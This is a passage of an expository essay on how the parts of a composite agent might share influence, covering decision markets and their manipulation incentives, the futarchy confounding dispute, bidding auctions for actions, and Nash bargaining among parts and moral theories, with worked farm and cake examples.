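If parts gain influence only by predicting accurately, each has a reason to make the world unpredictable to the others. Ana could sow a field in a secret pattern and bet on where the first shoots will appear. Critch's formula gives some protection because it takes the agent's actions as given, so a part gains no weight just by choosing one. If the record includes the sowing pattern, Ruth's forecast of the shoots is as good as Ana's, but the formula doesn't help if Ana can act without the record showing it.

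A part in control can also choose which observations the agent makes. Suppose the farm has one moisture sensor. Ana works in the meadow and Ruth works by the stream, and in both places the true chance of a damp reading is 90 per cent. Each sister knows this about the place where she works but thinks the chance is only 50 per cent in the other place. If the sisters start with equal weights, ten readings from the meadow, nine of them damp, would move the odds to about 40 to 1 in Ana's favour. Ten similar readings from the stream would do the same for Ruth.

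If the sister with more influence decides where the sensor goes, and each would put it where she works, the sister who starts with control will probably keep it and end up with almost all the influence. She will have predicted better, but only on the observations she chose.

If the sisters agreed on a whole policy in advance, it would include the sensor's position, and Critch's recursion would account for how the readings affect later weights and decisions. In a market where the sisters bet one reading at a time, Ana pays for her tickets but pays Ruth nothing for keeping the sensor in the meadow. Even the joint policy protects Ruth only as judged by her own expectations. She trusts her opinion of the meadow, so she may gladly agree to leave the sensor there.

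The problem is worse when the forecaster also recommends the action. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives an example using the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. A forecaster who gives probability p to what happens scores 2p minus the sum of the squares of all her probabilities. Suppose a new seed has ten equally likely yields, while burning the field is certain to yield nothing. An honest forecast scores 0.1 for the seed and 1 for the fire, so a forecaster rewarded by this score would recommend burning the field.

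### Shifting a price so that the right bet counts

A decision market has a separate market for each available action, which forecasts what would happen if the decision-maker took that action. The decision-maker compares the forecasts and picks an action, and bets on the other actions are void. In the usual design, each trader replaces the current forecast with her own and is paid the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. The example below uses log loss with its sign reversed as the score.

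Suppose the farm will use whichever of two drying methods, A or B, has the higher forecast chance of success. The market forecasts are 10 per cent for A and 65 per cent for B. A trader knows the true chances are 62 per cent for A and 65 per cent for B.

| Trader's report for A and B | Method the farm uses | True chance of success | Trader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 and 65 (honest) | B | 65% | 0 |
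| 66 and 65 | A | 62% | 0.800 |
| 62 and 61 | A | 62% | 0.804 |

An honest report corrects a huge error about A, but the farm uses B and the trader earns nothing. By reporting 66 for A she gets the farm to use it, and her expected gain is

0.62 × ln(0.66/0.10) + 0.38 × ln(0.34/0.90) = 0.80.

She does slightly better by being honest about A and understating B, because the farm then never tests her forecast for B. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that a trader loses nothing by such manipulation once the market is void.

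Other traders have little reason to correct her. If one of them lowers A from 66 to 62, the farm switches to B and the trader earns nothing from the correction. A trader who raises B from 61 to 65 can expect to earn 0.003.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, reports that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave the first formal account of this problem in 2010. Othman and Sandholm showed that a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking action can get a single expert to reveal which action that is. But with several traders, no scoring rule makes an honest forecast each trader's best report.

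### What it costs to make honesty pay

Chen and colleagues restore the incentive to report honestly by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing each payment by that chance. Suppose the farm uses the favourite 95 per cent of the time and the other method 5 per cent of the time. If the trader is honest, the farm probably uses B. But if it uses A, she receives 20 times the usual score, so her expected gain from A is 0.05 × 20 × 0.804, or 0.804. Reporting 66 instead would make A the favourite but reduce her expected gain to 0.800. Getting A chosen no longer benefits her, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

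*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that canceling out the chances matters because they depend on the final forecasts, which only the last trader can know when she reports.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a payment rule can make honesty every trader's uniquely best choice only if every action has some chance of being chosen. If an action has no chance, two traders whose beliefs differ only about that action expect the same payment from any given report. The same reports are then best for both traders, even though their honest reports differ.

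With this remedy, the farm sometimes uses a method it expects to be worse, and the payments can be enormous. In the example, the trader gains 36 if the farm tries A and it works, and loses 17 if it fails. If the farm had a 1 per cent chance of trying A instead of 5 per cent, she would gain 182 when A worked. The possible payment grows without limit as the farm gets closer to always choosing the favourite. If the farm could afford to pay at most 10, it would have to give A at least an 18 per cent chance of being tried.

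The promise to randomise may also be hard to believe. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who would occasionally have to hire the slower of two software developers and admit that such a promise is not credible.

Parts that stake their influence face a further difficulty, because the most any part can win is all of it. The proof also assumes that traders are indifferent to risk, which Kelly bettors are not. It covers only one report at a time, so a trader who reports repeatedly may still mislead the others early and profit from their mistakes later.

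Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid randomising by asking an expert for a recommendation and selling her shares in the result. Suppose each share pays £1 if the chosen method works, and the price rises steadily from almost nothing for the first share to £1 for the hundredth. If the expert thinks B has a 65% chance of working and recommends it, she should buy shares until the price reaches 65p. She would then hold 65 shares and expect a profit of £21.13. If she recommends A, which she gives a 62% chance, she should buy 62 shares and expect £19.22. She therefore recommends the better method, and its chance of success can be inferred from the number of shares she buys.

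They prove that any rule under which an honest recommendation and an honest forecast are both always optimal amounts to giving or selling shares like these. Such a rule can reveal the expected utility of the recommended action, but it cannot give the expert a positive incentive to be honest about anything else, such as how variable the results will be.

With several experts, nobody can be allowed to bet on failure, and an expert whose information turns out to be worthless still expects to be paid. The model also assumes a common prior, which Ana and Ruth do not have. If a composite agent paid its parts this way, the parts' influence would not follow Bayes' rule, because a part could gain just by owning shares in a successful plan.

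*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of observable proxies for each action's consequences. The experts' scores then do not depend on which action the decision-maker chooses, so the decision-maker does not need to randomise. But the proxies must be observable even for actions nobody takes, and Ana and Ruth must agree on how the proxies relate to the real question, as with the painkiller test on worms.

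### Effects or only correlations

Conditional prices can also mislead when every trader is honest. Suppose the sisters' herd is sick in half of all years, and calling the vet always raises the chance of a profit by 20 percentage points, from 20 to 40 in a sick year and from 70 to 90 in a healthy one. They call the vet in 90 per cent of sick years and 10 per cent of healthy ones. A ticket on a profit that is void unless they call the vet is worth 45p, while one that is void if they do is worth 65p. Both prices are accurate, but anyone who took the difference between them to be the effect of calling the vet would stop calling.

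This problem was the subject of a public dispute in 2025 about futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional price shows how likely a result is if people observe a decision, which can differ from how likely it is if they make that decision. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the same argument earlier, using the example of Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack on the United States. In the example, the two were correlated, though neither caused the other, because the chances of both depended on whether Kim Jong-Un still led North Korea.

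The problem remains even if the decision follows the prices. Suppose the farm will sow whichever of two fields has the higher price. The top field has a 60 per cent chance of a good crop. The bottom field has a 90 per cent chance if its soil is good and a 20 per cent chance if it is bad. Good and bad soil are equally likely, so its overall chance is 55 per cent. There is an even chance that one trader will test the soil just before trading closes, too late for anyone else to react.

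If the test finds good soil, that trader pushes the price up, and if it finds bad soil, she pushes it below 60p. A ticket on the bottom field therefore counts only if the test finds good soil or if there is no test. Across those cases the crop succeeds two times in three, so traders who are indifferent to risk should pay 67p. If nobody tests the soil, the farm sows the bottom field because its price is 67p against 60p for the other, even though the bottom field is the worse choice.

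Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If the farm sometimes chose a field by lot and tickets counted only then, a ticket on the bottom field would be worth 55p. This is close to the remedy Chen and colleagues propose, and it also means sometimes choosing the worse option. Someone with many decisions to make can keep this rare. She could announce that she will make one decision in a thousand by lot and void the markets on all the others. Traders could then use the same money in all thousand markets, since only one will count.

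Both sides therefore agree that ordinary conditional prices can mislead. How serious the flaw is depends on how often a decision reflects information that traders lacked when they set their prices. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further, arguing that futarchy confuses prediction markets with decision markets, which affect what they predict. This contrast is too sharp, since traders in an ordinary prediction market can sometimes affect the outcome too.

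For a composite agent, the dispute reveals a difference between Critch's formula and an internal market. The formula treats each action as fixed from outside, but parts that trade conditional tickets are betting on what will happen if the agent chooses that action, and its choice may reveal something they didn't know.

### An auction for the right to act

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. Its parts are hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. An auction decides which hypothesis the agent follows:

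1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can never bid more than its wealth.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid.
3. The winning hypothesis receives the reward that the action brings.
4. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money whenever the agent follows it, and eventually cannot afford to win. In one version, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so none is shut out forever, but the average paid out per round shrinks to zero. Over the first 1,000 rounds, all the hypotheses together receive about 12. Since no hypothesis can go into debt, the promises the agent follows exceed the rewards it receives by at most 0.012 a round on average.

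The auction is one way to meet a more general standard of rationality, which has two requirements. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must either eventually stop rejecting it or keep testing it and find that the rewards fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

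This standard gives sensible advice even when predicting its own choice would give an agent a reason to choose differently. Suppose a safe option pays 0.5, while a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the safe option would conclude that the risky one was better, and an agent that knew it would choose the risky option would conclude that the safe one was better. In the auction, a hypothesis that wins by promising 0.9 from the risky option pays 0.9 and receives nothing. A hypothesis that wins by promising 0.5 from the safe option breaks even, and in the long run the agent almost always chooses the safe option.

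Steering does less harm here than in a prediction market. A hypothesis that makes its promise come true has produced the reward the agent wanted, and it earns nothing by making results hard for others to predict. But the theory considers only the reward from the current decision. If today's action affects which decisions the agent faces later, a hypothesis in control could steer the agent towards decisions where that hypothesis does well, and the auction would not charge it for doing so.

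The auction does not produce a shared prior either. The agent estimates the reward of the option it takes but doesn't need to have a credence in every claim. In the long run the agent avoids Dutch books, because its average reward is at least as high as any payoff that an efficient program can show to be guaranteed. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger standard could make the agent's estimates coherent, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit.

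The standard also permits very different behaviour. When two such agents play a game against each other, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, they can learn either to cooperate or to defect.

### Betting on beliefs, bidding for actions and voting on values

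Richard Ngo, who writes about the theory of rational agents, has sketched a model that also lets the parts decide what counts as a reward. He calls it a messy toy model and credits many of its ideas to Garrabrant and Demski. Its traders can take part in three institutions at once:

| Institution | What traders do | How it affects their money |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Bet on what the agent will observe | Accurate forecasts earn money |
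| Action auction | Bid to control the agent for a number of steps | Bids cost money; actions that bring reward or raise expected future value earn it |
| Value election | Vote on which actions and states have value | Votes cost money |

Traders also pay for the computation they use, so traders that do similar calculations can save money by merging. The traders that earn the most from forecasts and actions have the most to spend on votes. Ngo expects them to vote for values they can describe in concepts they already use.

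Several people who discussed the model worried that traders could win bets by steering what happens. One pointed out that a trader could take an action and move the market at the same time, earning extra money and an outsized share of control. Another suggested that a trader who cares only about accurate forecasts would do best to create as much chaos as possible, of a kind that only it could predict.

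A third objection was that a wealthy trader could vote for rewards it can easily earn, use the income to buy more votes, and stay in power. Ngo replied that people sometimes behave like this, for example when they join a cult and then look for evidence that it is right, so a realistic model should allow for it. But he gave three reasons why it need not be the usual result.

If a reward is easy to earn, other traders will bid for it, and the price of control will rise until little profit remains. The wealthy trader would need a reward that only it could earn, which is harder to arrange. Votes could also become more expensive as a trader buys more. Under quadratic voting, where the cost is the square of the number of votes, a trader with 100 times as much money can buy only 10 times as many votes. Finally, other traders can still earn money from forecasts. The wealthy trader could try to stop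 them by keeping the agent somewhere dark where nothing happens, but the others would vote to give that outcome a low value.

The last reply also helps against chaos, but only while the other traders have enough money to outvote the one causing it. Ngo acknowledges this limit for the dark room. On prices, the critic answered that a trader that already owns most of the money could choose a task anyone can do and keep outbidding everyone else for it. It would make little profit but remain in control. The critic saw no real solution except to make the agent explore at random or give money to other traders at random.

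Some learning systems also have a source of reward that their parts cannot vote away. Ngo would represent it by subsidising certain traders. If people have an inborn response to social status, the model could include a trader that cares about status and receives a steady income. Like the allowances in the auction, subsidies and random gifts protect an agent from capture by giving money to parts that have not earned it. They also prevent the concentration that premise 4 predicts, because no part can end up with all the influence while the others keep receiving money.

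## Nash bargaining among the parts

Subsidies and random gifts keep weak parts going whether or not the stronger parts agreed to provide them. The parts could instead bargain over what the agent will do. John Nash proposed the standard solution to bargaining problems in 1950. His solution also provides starting values for the influence weights, whereas Critch's theorem covers only how the weights should change.

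### The largest product of gains

Every bargain has a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob's robot will throw the cake away unless they agree on its instructions, so the disagreement point is 0 for each of them. The Nash solution is the policy that maximises

(Alice's expected utility − her disagreement utility) × (Bob's expected utility − his disagreement utility).

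Each expectation uses that person's own beliefs. Policies that leave either person worse off than no agreement are excluded because, as *unpacking geometric rationality* points out, two losses could otherwise multiply to a large positive number.

Nash proved that, if the parties can choose by lottery, his is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- no other policy is better for one party and at least as good for the other;
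- parties in identical positions gain the same amount;
- the units and zero points in which the parties measure utility make no difference;
- removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

Critics mostly dispute the last condition. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, mention an objection by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who thought that what a party can reasonably demand might depend on the best result available to her, even if she would never have got it.

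The Nash bargaining solution needs no common scale of utility. If Alice multiplies all her utilities by ten, writing 300 for a whole cake instead of 30, every product becomes ten times as large and the same policy wins. *unpacking geometric rationality* compares this to multiplying Alice's pay in dollars by Bob's in yen. The product still grows when either earns more, and no exchange rate is needed. If the robot maximized an equally weighted sum instead, Alice's new numbers would make it give her the whole cake after a red reading and half of it after a green one, although her preferences had not changed.

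### Bargaining before the reading and after it

Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's sensor will report red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure of green. If they bargain before the reading, these are the main candidates:

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 | 729 |
| All to Alice if red, half each if green | 29 | 18 | 522 |
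| Half each, whatever the colour | 20 | 20 | 400 |

No lottery does better than 729, so they agree to bet on the colour.

If they wait for the reading and then bargain, the colour no longer matters to anyone. The Nash product is 0 if either of them gets the whole cake and 400 if they split it, so they split it. Before the reading, each would have valued this arrangement at 20, which is 7 less than the bet.

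Bargaining afresh also requires them to cancel any earlier bet, because whoever has won it has no reason to renegotiate.

The advance bargain also fixes the starting weights. A small change of policy that alters Alice's expectation by a and Bob's by b changes the logarithm of the product by about

a / (Alice's gain) + b / (Bob's gain).

At the Nash solution, no available change in policy makes the total positive when each person's change in expected utility is divided by their gain. The policy therefore also maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with each person's weight proportional to 1 divided by that person's gain. Alice and Bob each gain 27, so they start with equal weights. By Critch's theorem, the weights then shift towards the person whose beliefs better predicted the readings. Nash bargaining replaces betting only if the parties keep renegotiating.

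A party gets more weight if it has a better alternative to using the robot. Suppose Bob could get 22 without the robot, while Alice would still get nothing. The Nash solution is then a lottery in which the robot makes the bet with probability 3/4, and with probability 1/4 splits the cake after a red reading and gives Bob all of it after a green one. Alice expects 24.75 and Bob 27.5, and her starting weight is 2/11.

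At that weight the two policies in the lottery tie, so the weights alone don't determine how often the robot should follow each. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* notes this problem and suggests altering the utility functions slightly so that no ties remain. It also warns that a party may exaggerate her alternative. If Bob had nothing to fall back on but persuaded Alice that he could get 22, his expectation would rise from 27 to 27.5 and hers would fall to 24.75.

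### Reasons to bargain again

Parts might want to bargain again because the more accurate part can lose influence through bad luck, as Ana could in the early coin tosses. If the farm must make its biggest decision before she recovers, a new bargain would restore her influence in time.

But Ana can see this risk when she bargains in advance. If losing her say over the big decision would be a disaster, her utility function will reflect that, and the agreement will limit what she stakes on the early tosses. This is a good reply as long as the parts know roughly which decisions are coming; otherwise, they may stake influence they will badly need later.

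Someone who thinks the gains from betting are spurious has another reason to prefer fresh bargains. Critch gave Filan an example about their own interview. A guest agrees to use some recording software because he assumes it protects his privacy, while the host knows it doesn't. Both like the plan, but the guest later regrets it. Critch described a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, because a plan that exploits such mistakes may also be the one that gets people to cooperate.

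Parties who distrust their own opinions can allow for this in the advance bargain. Suppose Alice and Bob each think that either Alice's theory of the sensor or Bob's is right. If each gives their own theory less than a 71 per cent chance, neither is more than two thirds sure of winning, and the advance bargain splits the cake. Ruling out bets altogether can also prevent an agreement. If each could get 22 elsewhere, both would accept the bet but reject an equal split. The objection still applies when a party is overconfident and doesn't know it. Critch would prefer the parties to share their information first, which would help the podcast guest but not two people who disagree only because of their priors.

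Bargaining afresh could also protect the agent if its surroundings change, since a part that has predicted badly so far may be the one that understands the new conditions. But this seems wasteful. If Ana and Ruth went back to equal weights after every toss, the farm would lose everything it had learned from the tosses, and an outsider could exploit it as he did when its weights were fixed. Easley and colleagues propose small, shrinking additions to every weight, which keep weak parts from losing all their weight and preserve most of the evidence. If the parts think a change is possible, their priors already allow for it.

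Finally, skill at forecasting the weather seems a bad way to settle disputes about value, such as whether the promise to the sisters' mother protects the orchard. Ruth could reply that nobody is treating the weather as evidence about promises, and that she accepted less say over the orchard in dry weeks in return for more in wet ones, a trade she could have refused. This answer works if the sisters' values are like tastes, but it is less convincing if each believes the other is making a moral mistake, because a fair trade can still put the wrong person in charge of the orchard. This seems the hardest of the four reasons to answer, though it supports keeping certain questions out of the betting more than bargaining afresh about everything.

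### Possible selves who share a wallet

Scott Garrabrant uses Nash bargaining to derive the bets. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), he imagines someone who must choose for a group without knowing which member she will be. A utilitarian maximises the members' average expected utility, and an egalitarian maximises the lowest. Both need a common scale for the members' utilities. Given a zero point for each member and a probability of being each one, there is always a scale on which the two agree. They then both choose the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the members' gains, each raised to the power of the probability of being that member.

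In the cake example, dividing each person's utility by 27 makes the bet worth 1 to both. No policy then gives both of them more than 1, so the egalitarian chooses the bet. Their average utility cannot exceed 1 either, because the bet already maximises the average logarithm of their utilities. If some policy had a higher average utility, giving it a small chance of replacing the bet would raise the average logarithm, since ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small.

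Garrabrant then treats one person's possible futures as the members of a group. Suppose Ana has £100, is 60 per cent sure that a coin will land heads, and can bet at even odds. Heads-Ana is the person she will be if it lands heads, and tails-Ana is the person she will be otherwise. Each values money in proportion to its amount, and the disagreement point is having none. If Ana stakes £x on heads, the weighted product is

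(100 + x)^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4.

The product weighted by probabilities is 100 if she bets nothing and 0 if she bets everything. It is highest, at 102, when she bets the Kelly stake of £20. The Kelly stake maximises this product for other bets too, because maximising a product weighted by probabilities is the same as maximising the expected logarithm.

Bargaining also improves on dividing the money between the selves. Suppose a winning bet pays only 95p for each pound staked. If heads-Ana bets £60 on heads and tails-Ana bets £40 on tails, Ana ends with £117 after a head or £78 after a tail. The Nash bargain is a single bet of £17.89 on heads, which leaves her with £117 after a head or £82.11 after a tail.

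The derivation avoids two assumptions behind the usual case for Kelly betting, logarithmic utility and a long series of bets. It assumes instead that Ana should be fair to her possible selves, and someone who only wants the highest expected wealth will see no reason to be. Garrabrant is also unsure whether to apply it when Ana's utility is already roughly logarithmic in money, since bargaining among her selves would then make her maximise the logarithm of a logarithm.

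### The couple who changed cities

Garrabrant acknowledges that geometric rationality, his name for this approach, conflicts with standard expected utility theory. It violates the independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one option to another must keep that preference when the same chance of a third option is added to both.

In his example, a husband wants to move to Boston and his wife wants to move to Atlanta. The husband also has an 80 per cent chance of being offered a job in California, which would suit him far better than either city and her about as well as Boston. Suppose Boston is worth 4 to each of them, Atlanta is worth 1 to him and 6 to her, and California is worth 10 to him and 4 to her.

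| Plan | Husband expects | Wife expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Atlanta | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 4 | 35.2 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 4.4 | 36.1 |

If the couple can choose only between Boston and Atlanta, they pick Boston. Once a job in California is also possible, they plan to move to Atlanta if they don't end up in California, because the husband already benefits so much from the chance of the job.

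If the offer then falls through, Garrabrant says the couple would refuse to pay even a little to switch to Boston, because Atlanta was the wife's share of a bargain that covered both possibilities. As *unpacking geometric rationality* notes, this protects her only if they remember the plan and don't treat each decision in isolation. If they bargained again, they would move to Boston and the wife would lose what she had been promised, just as Alice loses her winnings if Bob can reopen the bet after a red reading.

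A weighted sum of the couple's utilities can describe either decision on its own. The weights are equal when the choice is between Boston and Atlanta, and the wife's weight is 65 per cent when California is possible. No fixed pair of weights makes the couple strictly prefer Boston in the first case and Atlanta as the fallback in the second. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* credits Garrabrant with a similar point about whole economies. People who care about some event may spend their money preparing for it and have less influence if it doesn't happen, so adding a chance of the event can change what the economy does even if the event doesn't happen.

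### Bargaining between moral theories

A single person may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that she treat the theories as delegates to a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this precise by applying the Nash solution, with each theory's gain raised to the power of her credence in it. She uses the same beliefs about the facts for every theory, so seeing a week of rain doesn't change any theory's weight.

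The main rival approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of how good an option is on each theory, weighted by the agent's credence in that theory. This requires a common unit of value for all the theories, which may not exist and which the Nash solution does not need. The Nash solution also gives the same answer whether the agent lists a theory once with a credence of 40 per cent or as two identical theories with 20 per cent each.

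The theories are not actually negotiating, however, so no fact determines what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possible disagreement points, including the worst available result on each theory, the result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and doing nothing. The choice can greatly change the solution. Suppose someone gives 99 per cent credence to a theory on which spending her budget on people is worth 101 and spending it on insects is worth 100. On the other theory, spending it on people is worth 0 and spending it on insects is worth 1. If the disagreement point is 0 on both theories, the Nash solution spends everything on insects. If it is the value of the worse option on each theory (100 on the first and 0 on the second), the solution is a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of spending the budget on people.

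The disagreement point is also hard to define for the parts of an agent. They usually cannot leave, so someone has to decide what counts as failing to agree, and that decision helps set their weights. With more than two parts, defining it is harder still, because some of them might carry on without the rest.

The answer also depends on how the person groups her decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. The utilitarian theory mildly favours killing the one person and strongly favours giving the money to reduce extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and mildly favours giving the money to help homeless people.

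If Jenny treats these as two separate bargains, with the worse option on each theory as the disagreement point, she tosses a coin for each. If she treats them as one, she follows each theory on the question where it has more at stake, so she lets the two die and funds the extinction work. On Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, this is worth 9 on both theories, while the coin tosses are worth 0 on average. The cake case has the same structure. Alice and Bob must decide what to do after a red reading and what to do after a green one, and they do better by settling both together. But nobody can bargain over every decision she will ever face, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

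People who are torn between causes often divide their money. The Nash solution allows this, but when each theory values a cause in proportion to the money it receives, the solution equally allows a suitably weighted lottery that gives the whole sum to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their money would accept the lottery. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) instead gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it and lets the theories trade. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) also develops a bargaining approach that supports proportional division, and notes that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

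In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the Nash approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls the comparison an open question.

### What the farm believes after a bargain

Ana and Ruth both want a good crop, so any weights they agree on determine the farm's credence in a dry week. If they bargain over one decision at a time, that credence depends on what they are deciding. As before, cutting the hay is worth 80 by Ana's credences and 30 by Ruth's. Suppose the hay is worthless if they can't agree. The Nash solution then depends on the value of waiting.

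| Value of waiting | Chance that the farm cuts | Ana's weight | Farm's credence in a dry week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 86% | 30% | 45% |
| 50 | 42% | 40% | 50% |
| 54 | 9% | 48% | 54% |

In each row the farm decides by lottery, which makes sense for a Bayesian only if cutting and waiting are equally good. No single prior makes them equally good in all three cases. A set of priors does not explain the lotteries either, because a cautious farm that judged each option by its lowest expected utility across the range from 30 to 80 per cent would wait every time.

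This inconsistency leaves both sisters worse off than they could be. Suppose waiting is worth 45 in one field and 54 in another. If they bargain over the fields separately, Ana expects a total of 131.3 and Ruth expects 84.1. If they agreed to cut the first field with a 99 per cent chance and wait in the second, Ana would expect 133.7 and Ruth slightly more than before. They would get an improvement like this by bargaining over both fields together, because one pair of weights, and so one credence, would apply to both. If the sisters bargained once over everything the farm might ever do, the farm would have one prior from the start, and the weights within it would shift with the accuracy of each sister's predictions.
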